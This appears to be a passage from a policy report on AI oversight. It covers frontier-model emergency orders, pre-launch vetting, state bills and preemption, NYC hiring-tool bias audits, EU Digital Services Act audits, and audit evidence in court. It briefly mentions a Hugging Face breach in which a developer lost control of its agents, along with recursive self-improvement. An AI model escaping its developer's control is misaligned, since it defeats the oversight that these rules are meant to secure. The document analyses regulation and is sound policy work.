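The Secretary could therefore keep the model off the market for 45 days before a court could review the evidence, and for 135 days in total without a renewal. That is a long time if the Secretary is wrong. But delaying the order until after a court case would give the criminals more time to attack.

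A developer that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. If the model brought in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, a single daily fine of $10 million would not make obeying more profitable than disobeying. The stronger threats are a court injunction and criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violated an order.

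How often the Secretary could use this power depends on what "imminent catastrophic risk" means. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a mass-casualty or billion-dollar incident. On a broad reading, a model that creates a material risk today qualifies, even if nobody is planning an attack, so the Secretary could suspend the imagined model on 1 March. On a narrow reading, the harm itself must be close, so the Secretary would have to wait for something like the evidence of 10 July. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and the bill's separate treatment of inadequate safeguards, but the definition also allows the broad one.

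### Vetting before launch

In the example, the model had been on sale for 131 days when the IVO found an imminent risk. Supporters of mandatory vetting want someone to check the most dangerous models before the public can use them. Evidence of imminent harm may arrive only when an attack is under way, too late for an order to prevent it. A reviewer with the power to block the launch could have required the developer to limit access to vetted users from the first day.

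The main developers disagree about who should decide whether to block a model. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let the government block a model that failed its tests, while OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would leave the decision to the company. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), Microsoft has since called for government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. President Trump set up federal review before release by executive order in June 2026, but it is voluntary for now.

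Opponents of vetting argue that a government can't keep up with the pace of releases. If a developer finished a new model every ten weeks and each review took six weeks, customers would still get a new model every ten weeks, but each would arrive six weeks late. Power companies and hospitals that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own software would also have to wait, while criminals might use a comparable foreign model that nobody had reviewed. Giving defenders access during the review would reduce this harm, much as OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking features to a group of testers.

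A mistaken rating matters more when it can block a launch. The imagined audit of 1,000 deployments failed 90 safe ones and 80 unsafe ones. With mandatory vetting, all 170 would stay off the market until the developer fixed the problem or the reviewer corrected the mistake. If the FRONTIER Act's rules applied to them, all 170 could go on sale, and their developers would get a list of recommended fixes. The choice between the two systems depends on how much worse it is to sell an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Selling the 80 unsafe models could easily be much worse than delaying the 90 safe ones if the models could help cripple a power grid, but probably not if they were ordinary chatbots.

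An official whose approval is required for every launch can use that power for other purposes, such as delaying a company that has criticised the government. Emergency powers can also be abused, but the FRONTIER Act would make abuse easier to detect by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days of each order and publish every final order, with limited redactions. The Act would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

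A vetting law could include the same protections and let the developer launch if officials hadn't objected by a deadline. The deadline would limit delay and political leverage, but an understaffed office might then let dangerous models through without examining them. Reviewing only models that cross a capability threshold would make the work more manageable. This seems the most defensible form of vetting, provided testers can tell which models cross the threshold.

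### California's ASSURE Act

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) on 7 December 2026, the first day of the state's new legislative session. It is a bill, not a law, and may change considerably. It would amend SB 53 in several ways, according to Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026):

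- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, meaning those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.
- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
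- The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

Newsweek reports that these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. Bauer-Kahan's office doesn't say that the state would generally have to approve each launch, so the bill seems closer to the FRONTIER Act than to mandatory vetting. But the bill would require a risk assessment before anyone used the model, even inside the company. An embedded evaluator might see a problem during training, months before an outside auditor would. Because the state would assign the evaluators, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

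The bill would cover more companies than SB 53 does. It lowers the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, a detailed commentary on the text (Mowshowitz, 2026). The bill also treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach is part of the reason for the FRONTIER Act. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report that breach to the government, and notes that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. The Illinois bill's text had a similar gap, because it counted loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it caused death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would probably cover a breach in which a developer lost control of its agents but nobody was hurt.

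Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor the ASSURE Act. Mowshowitz endorses it, assuming legislators will fix its technical problems, and lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have spoken in its favour in a personal capacity.

The same sponsors support SB 27, a bill to slow AI development. It would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power that developers use for frontier research and delay them from using new models to automate it. These measures could slow work on all of a company's future models, whereas an order under the ASSURE Act could stop a particular model.

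### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

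The court requirement would protect developers from a mistaken or politically motivated official, because an independent judge would examine the evidence before the model came off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a judge might not see that evidence until 45 days after the order. But a court may need days or weeks to understand a technical dispute, and in the power grid example the attack could happen before the court ruled. One compromise would be a provisional order that lapsed after perhaps five days unless a judge extended it.

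Dropping the licence would make it easier to find evaluators, because few organisations can examine a frontier model. It would also remove the threat of losing the licence, the FRONTIER Act's main penalty for a careless or lenient verifier. The draft seems to be a retreat from Anthropic's June framework, which called for licensed evaluators.

### Who regulates: Congress or the states

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still pass laws that protect children, govern their own use of AI or regulate the businesses that deploy it. For example, a state could regulate an employer that used a hiring tool, as long as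 it put no duties on the developer of the underlying model.

The word "new" could cause a dispute. Illinois might argue that its audit duty isn't new if it was already law when Congress acted. The sponsors evidently disagree, but a court would have to interpret the bill's wording.

The FRONTIER Act would probably block the ASSURE Act's embedded evaluators and incident reports, which fall within the three areas. It doesn't list emergency orders, so California might keep its power to suspend a model, although a developer would surely argue that this power interferes with the federal system.

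Supporters of a federal override argue that developers sell the same model in every state and shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. One strict state can in effect set policy for the whole country, because few developers would build a separate model for it. Two governments could also give a developer conflicting orders in an emergency.

Opponents worry that Congress would replace existing laws with an untested system. If the federal Under Secretary were lax, the states couldn't make up for it. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws as soon as it passed, but the first federal compliance audits wouldn't be due until a year later. If it passed in June 2027, it would cancel the Illinois audit immediately, and no federal audit would be due until June 2028.

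The federal FRONTIER Act would be tougher than the Illinois law in some respects. A violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois, and state attorneys general could sue to collect the federal fines. Unlike the Illinois law, the federal bill would also cover a company with revenue of $60 million that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. But it would not cover a company with revenue of $600 million that had spent only $500 million on AI, which the Illinois law covers if the company has trained a frontier model.

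Illinois has a less drastic way to avoid duplicate work. Its act lets a developer comply by following a federal law if the state's emergency management agency finds that law, including its audit requirements, at least substantially equivalent. Companies would avoid a second audit, and Illinois could still enforce its own rules if the federal ones proved weaker. But developers wouldn't have a single national standard, because each state would decide whether the federal law was good enough.

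The Great American AI Act draft would override a wider range of state laws than the FRONTIER Act, but only for three years, while the FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. The three-year limit would at least force Congress to review the system once there was evidence on how it worked.

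OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to relieve developers of the burden of state AI laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, but a leaked draft from the company would have overridden some state laws. After criticism, Anthropic conceded the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Encode AI and Secure AI Project are working for stronger state laws. Mowshowitz argues the danger has become too urgent to wait for a federal bill.

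The White House has directly opposed at least one state bill, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. The bill died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter calling it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator. Congress has been reluctant to override state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

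Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard and tougher oversight. Another state law, New York's RAISE Act, will apply to developers from 1 January 2027, two days before that Congress begins.

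## Published audits of systems in use: hiring tools and online platforms

New York City and the European Union require some companies to pay for yearly independent audits of systems in use and to publish the results. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools and has applied since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first two rounds of audits in 2024 and 2025. Neither law requires a system to pass an audit before people can use it, so the audits rely on publicity, recommendations and the threat of a fine.

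### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main result is each group's impact ratio, its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 45% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but not proof of it. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out discrimination either. A tool that selects 90% of men and 75% of women has a ratio of 0.83 for women, although it rejects them two and a half times as often as men.

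Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the audit has no acceptance criterion. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, complies with this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city relied instead on applicants avoiding employers with biased tools, and on employers and software firms improving their tools to avoid embarrassment.

The audit also covers little of what could make a hiring tool unsafe. It compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by age or disability. The auditor does not have to check whether people with high scores do the job better.

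Even the comparison between men and women can fail to show the gap at the employer's actual cut-off. If a tool gives scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the retail chain, and 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.85. But at the chain's actual cut-off, which 30% of men and 21% of women pass in the earlier example, the ratio is 0.70.

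*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, which leaves much of this to the auditor. An employer can also leave out data from certain periods, as long as it discloses the choice.

### Who publishes an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

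| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Some of the employers don't use such tools and others use them in ways the law doesn't cover, so we can't conclude that 95% of them broke the law. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. Because the students didn't apply for any jobs, they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

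An outsider can't tell these cases apart because the employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The retail chain is covered because its recruiters never read an application that scores 70 or less. If they read every application and gave the score the same weight as experience and education, the chain could use the same software without an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

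Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing audit might mean that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply, and nobody outside the company can tell which. They suggest that the law cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. This would include some tools that hardly affect decisions, but it would leave little room to argue about whether a tool is covered.

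Companies have published more audits since then. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 published reports covering 116 audits, still a small number for a city of New York's size. There is no central register, so researchers have to search company websites one by one.

### What the published ratios leave out

In the published audit reports that the Cornell project collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

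Selective publication could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, and 40 of them find a ratio below 0.8. If 30 of the other 60 publish but only one of the 40 does, then 30 of the 31 published audits (97%) show no ratio below 0.8, compared with 60% of all the audits. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove this was happening, but one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

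An employer has a reason to hide a bad result, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it. The fine for hiding it is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, a year-long violation would cost $547,500. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost is about $5,500, which could well be less than the cost of defending a lawsuit.

The reports also leave out some groups. The city lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since a ratio based on a handful of people could be misleading. As a result, 20% of the ratios in the Cornell collection were missing, mostly those for indigenous applicants. Combining several years of data would give some of these groups a large enough sample.

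Averages can hide discrimination too. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. To see how this is possible, imagine a tool that screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
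|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

An audit of the combined figures would show no difference, although the tool would be steering Black applicants away from office work. The rules also allow employers that use the same software to pool their data, so a published ratio may mostly describe other companies' applicants. The 18 employers in the Cornell study had posted only 13 different reports between them.

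Few job seekers could use the reports. Students who couldn't find an audit within 30 minutes had clicked through 19 pages on average. The reports that students did find were mostly tables with little explanation, and some didn't mention that a lower ratio means a larger gap. They also gave no figures for human recruiters, so an applicant worried about a ratio of 0.75 couldn't tell whether a person would treat them more fairly. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by auditors who built software for these audits, also describes problems with the demographic groups, the metrics and the reliability of the data.

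The law has had some benefits. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City. Wright and colleagues think the most promising effect is that employers have to measure their results, discuss what their tools do and consider whether they need them. Before the law, hardly any data on the selection rates of commercial hiring tools was public. But nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. An employer that drops a biased tool may go back to recruiters who are more biased.

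### The review of the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers.

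*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT services firm, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible problems. According to the article, the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and when the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent only three to the right place.

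The two complaints in two years more likely reflect applicants not knowing they had anything to complain about than employers behaving well. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore harder to catch than one that published a flawed audit.

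Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. These changes address the right weakness, since the department can now look for violations itself instead of waiting for complaints. But the city doesn't appear to have publicly fined any employer under Local Law 144 so far.

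The federal government may withdraw the four-fifths guideline, the usual standard for judging the published impact ratios. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent its proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. New York employers would still have to publish their ratios, but readers would have even less official guidance on what counts as a bad ratio.

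Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions. The amendments don't require an audit. Local Law 144 does, but it doesn't prohibit the discrimination an audit may reveal.

### How the Digital Services Act audits work

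The Digital Services Act is much clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. A platform can't avoid an audit by describing its software differently, though it can challenge its designation in court.

The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the act and any commitments it has made under codes of conduct. Some duties are fairly concrete, such as letting users report illegal content, explaining decisions to remove posts and keeping a public archive of advertisements. Others require judgement, especially those to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

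Under the rules reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

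The company must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public versions, but the Commission and the national regulator get the complete ones. The Illinois law on frontier developers doesn't guarantee that officials can see what a company removed.

A negative opinion doesn't carry a penalty by itself. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only after establishing a breach. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit* cites this limit to advertise the firm's services.

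### What two rounds of audits found

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports negative opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round, all except Wikipedia. Gjorgjiev (2026) gives the overall results of the second round, and KPMG (2026) gives the results for individual duties in both rounds.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines in scope | 19 | 23 |
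| Audits published by early December | 19 | 21 |
| Negative overall | 18 | 19 |
| Individual opinions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual opinions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual opinions: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall and individual results differ so much because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checked 50 duties, and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the platform would have a 95% chance of a negative overall opinion. A negative overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a careless platform from one that made a single mistake in a transparency report. In the second round, only the adult video site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive one with comments, but few people would conclude from this that they are the two safest platforms in Europe.

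KPMG found that content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round of audits, and that many platforms still had trouble with their terms and conditions, their systems for reporting illegal content and their transparency reports.

The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% suggests that the audits are doing some good, but auditors may also have become more lenient, or companies may have learned what paperwork to prepare. The audit of the Google Play app store offers more direct evidence, because the report, which Google (2025) published in redacted form, has a separate category for failures the company had fixed, either by following its implementation report from the previous audit or during the year under review. These failures still count as negative, so the totals overstate how many faults remained at the end of the year.

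Publication also lets outsiders compare companies without asking them for data. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, for example, uses the reports to examine how social media platforms let influencers disclose that they have been paid for a post.

### How auditors handled vague duties

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), auditors in the first round mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that matched the act's formal requirements. Most opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones.

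Suppose a video platform finds that its recommendations could lead teenagers to videos that promote eating disorders, and it adds a warning label. An auditor who checks the paperwork will see a risk with a matching measure and may give a positive opinion. To judge whether the label works, the auditor would have to find out whether teenagers watch fewer of the videos once it appears.

Auditors have some excuse for avoiding that question, because no standard tells them how large a fall in viewing is enough. The risks also vary too much for any single method to cover them all. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) weigh up quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing risks that range from illegal content to gender-based violence. But an auditor whom the platform can replace also has a commercial reason to review only the paperwork.

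Platforms often supplied the missing standard themselves. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclosed benchmarks the platforms had defined. The DSA requires "timely" handling of reports about illegal content, for instance, and a platform might define that as answering 90% of them within two days. The auditor can measure performance against that benchmark, but a positive opinion means little if the benchmark is too easy. Disclosing the benchmark at least lets regulators and campaigners object to it, and the Commission could eventually set a common one.

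Even where a duty is more specific, the testing has often been shallow. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how selected audit reports handled three rules about algorithms: the limits on profiling minors, the duty to explain recommendations, and the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data. They found that methods varied considerably and the audits lacked technical depth. They propose that auditors simulate users and record how the algorithms respond, which would test the platform's behaviour as well as its documents. For example, an auditor could create accounts that behave like 15-year-olds with different interests and check whether the advertisements shown to them change with those interests.

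### From audit to enforcement

Auditors have sometimes given no opinion. In the first round, auditors issued four disclaimers of opinion on the systemic-risk duties, all for companies the Commission was already investigating over those duties. An auditor may reasonably want to avoid prejudging an official case, but the public then learns the least about the platforms of greatest concern to regulators. X's auditor did reach negative opinions even though the Commission was investigating X too, so a disclaimer wasn't the only possible response. KPMG reports that the investigations still limited what auditors could conclude in the second round.

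There is no clear public example of an audit that set off an investigation. The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, eleven months before X published its first audit. In December 2025 that case led to a €120 million fine, the first under the Digital Services Act, for the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks, the poor state of its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data.

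Audits could still influence enforcement in ways that outsiders can't see. The EU's detailed audit rules, which Lexaris reproduces, describe audits as a way to assess compliance early and inform regulators' work. The Commission can compare the full reports, ask a company why it rejected a recommendation, and use an admitted failure as evidence. A platform that expects this may fix a fault before the Commission opens a case, and a list of fines would not include that fix.

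## Audit findings in court

When someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, the company can offer an audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, or the person suing can offer it as evidence that the company knew of a danger. Some laws also include a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, including testing or verification. A settlement or a regulator's order can require a company to have its systems checked in future.

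Either side can use an audit report in court, depending on how the company responded to it. Suppose an auditor tells the retail chain in March that its hiring tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women. The report helps show that the chain acted responsibly if it drops the tool in April. But if it keeps using the tool, a woman rejected in November can use the report to show that the chain had known about the gap for eight months. US discrimination law doesn't always require proof of knowledge, but knowledge can support a claim that the discrimination was deliberate.

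### California's evidence rule

SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations, addresses lawsuits over harm from AI in one sentence. In the final text that GovBuddy reproduces, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can therefore consider the audit and still find that the developer was careless. Failing to meet one of these standards doesn't by itself make a company liable.

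The sentence refers to the fact of an audit, not its findings. A developer could argue that commissioning a proper audit shows care even if the result was bad, and a judge would presumably let the other side cite the result in response. The rule also cannot apply until the state identifies some standards, and the deadline for setting criteria is January 2028.

The bill was at first far more generous to companies. The March 2025 version made certification by a private body a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, objected that this would protect negligent companies. It gave the example of a fleet operator that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian,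 the family could recover nothing from the operator or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for faults, since anything they found might make later harm seem intentional.

The analysis also warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety and of certifiers lowering their standards to win clients. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which would have failed if the court found any admissible evidence contrary to it. This would have helped defendants less than it sounds, because anyone who sues for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway.

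By January 2026, a Senate floor analysis of SB 813 no longer listed any liability protection among the bill's provisions. The present wording came from amendments in July, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes as a response to feedback from interested groups. This wording is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California argued for when they opposed the original bill. They said that courts could already take a good standard into account, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights because of a bad one.

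### Stronger and weaker protections

Other states have chosen different rules, and several are not yet in force.

| Law | What a company gets | Main condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law | A defence against state penalties | It discovered the violation itself, for example by testing | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut, employment | A court may consider its anti-bias testing | None, but the court may look at the quality of the testing and the response to it | In force since October 2026 |
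| California SB 813 | An audit counts as relevant evidence | The audit follows an identified standard | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Connecticut, verification pilot | It can use verification as evidence in private injury and damage suits | It has made the fixes the verifier required | Starts in July 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | A defence against state enforcement | It found and cured the violation, and follows a recognised risk framework | Repealed before it took effect |

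Texas has the strongest protection now in force, and it does not require an outside auditor. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company is not liable to the state for a violation that it discovers through feedback or testing, or by following state guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative AI profile.

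The Texas defence doesn't expressly require a company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation and continued it, although a court might well refuse to read it that way. A separate rule stops the attorney general from suing if the company cures the violation within 60 days of a warning. The law also presumes that companies took reasonable care, but its main prohibitions depend on what a company intended, so it is unclear when this would matter. These protections apply only when the state sues, so they wouldn't stop an injured person from bringing an ordinary negligence claim.

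Colorado's 2024 act would have made its defence depend on fixing the violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, and the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), still expects companies to follow risk frameworks so they can show they were careful. The firm adds that the developer of a tool and the company using it can't shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract.

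The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) provides, in a section on employers that discriminate over sexual orientation, that using an automated tool is no defence. But a court may consider how good, recent and broad the employer's anti-bias testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. A poor test that nobody acted on would count for little under this rule.

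The second rule is part of a pilot programme with up to five verifiers. A company will be able to show a jury that its model passed, but only in a private suit over injury or property damage, and only for the kind of harm that the verifier examined. It loses this right if it misled the verifier, acted recklessly or failed to make a required fix. It can't use the verification against the attorney general at all. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, the Connecticut business group CBIA complains that this is not a true safe harbour. That is correct, but the programme is new, and the state has good reason not to let untested private verifiers limit its enforcement.

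### Getting an audit admitted

An audit report is a statement made outside court, so the hearsay rule can keep its findings out of evidence unless an exception applies. The auditor often has to testify. But the hearsay rule doesn't prevent a plaintiff from using the report to show that the company had been warned, because the warning matters whether or not it was accurate. An audit can therefore be easier to use as proof of what a company knew than as proof that its system was faulty.

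Before an auditor can testify as an expert in a US federal court, the judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable enough for the jury. The side offering the testimony has to show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, properly applied. Judges commonly ask whether others can test the method, how often it goes wrong and whether specialists accept it. State courts apply their own versions of this test.

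A comparison of men's and women's pass rates should hold up in court, since any statistician can repeat it. A test of a frontier model's hacking skills is easier to challenge, because its error rate is unknown and the result depends on the tester's prompts and the version of the model. An auditor who expects a dispute should keep the prompts and logs and ask the developer to save the exact model version tested.

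### Mobley v. Workday and legal privilege

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The leading case on AI hiring tools shows how far this exemption can extend.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and he argues that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

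On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for Workday's own bias tests. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, Workday had tested its Candidate Skills Match feature at its lawyers' direction to get legal advice, and had shared the results only with people who needed them for that purpose. The judge held that the privilege covers the data, the code and the results. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the lawyers had curated the data themselves.

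The judge also ruled that Workday didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the customers own it under their contracts with Workday. The plaintiffs may have to seek those records from the employers instead. Without them, an expert would struggle to calculate how often the tools rejected older applicants. The case is continuing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the discrimination claims under California law.

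The ruling doesn't make every fact about a tool secret. For example, an employer's hiring records don't become privileged just because a lawyer has analysed them. A company normally can't tell a jury that its tests were reassuring while refusing to show them, so Workday would probably have to give up the privilege if it wanted to use the tests in its defence. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make secrecy riskier by treating both anti-bias testing and the lack of it as relevant to a discrimination claim.

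A company has a weaker claim to keep a check secret if it would have needed the check anyway. After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for the bank Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, partly because the bank would have commissioned similar work even without a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees.

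An audit that a developer must partly publish, as Illinois will require from 2028, looks even less like confidential legal advice. Cooley warns that these audits may become evidence in lawsuits and tells developers to review the role of privilege beforehand. Developers will probably test privately under their lawyers' direction first, then bring in the official auditor once they expect to pass. The public report would then omit the earlier failures, though safety could still improve if developers fix the faults before the official audit.

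### When the auditor is the defendant

US courts have long limited claims against auditors by people who relied on a bad audit and lost only money. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an accounting firm generally owes a duty of care only to its client, though people the firm specifically meant to influence may bring a narrower claim.

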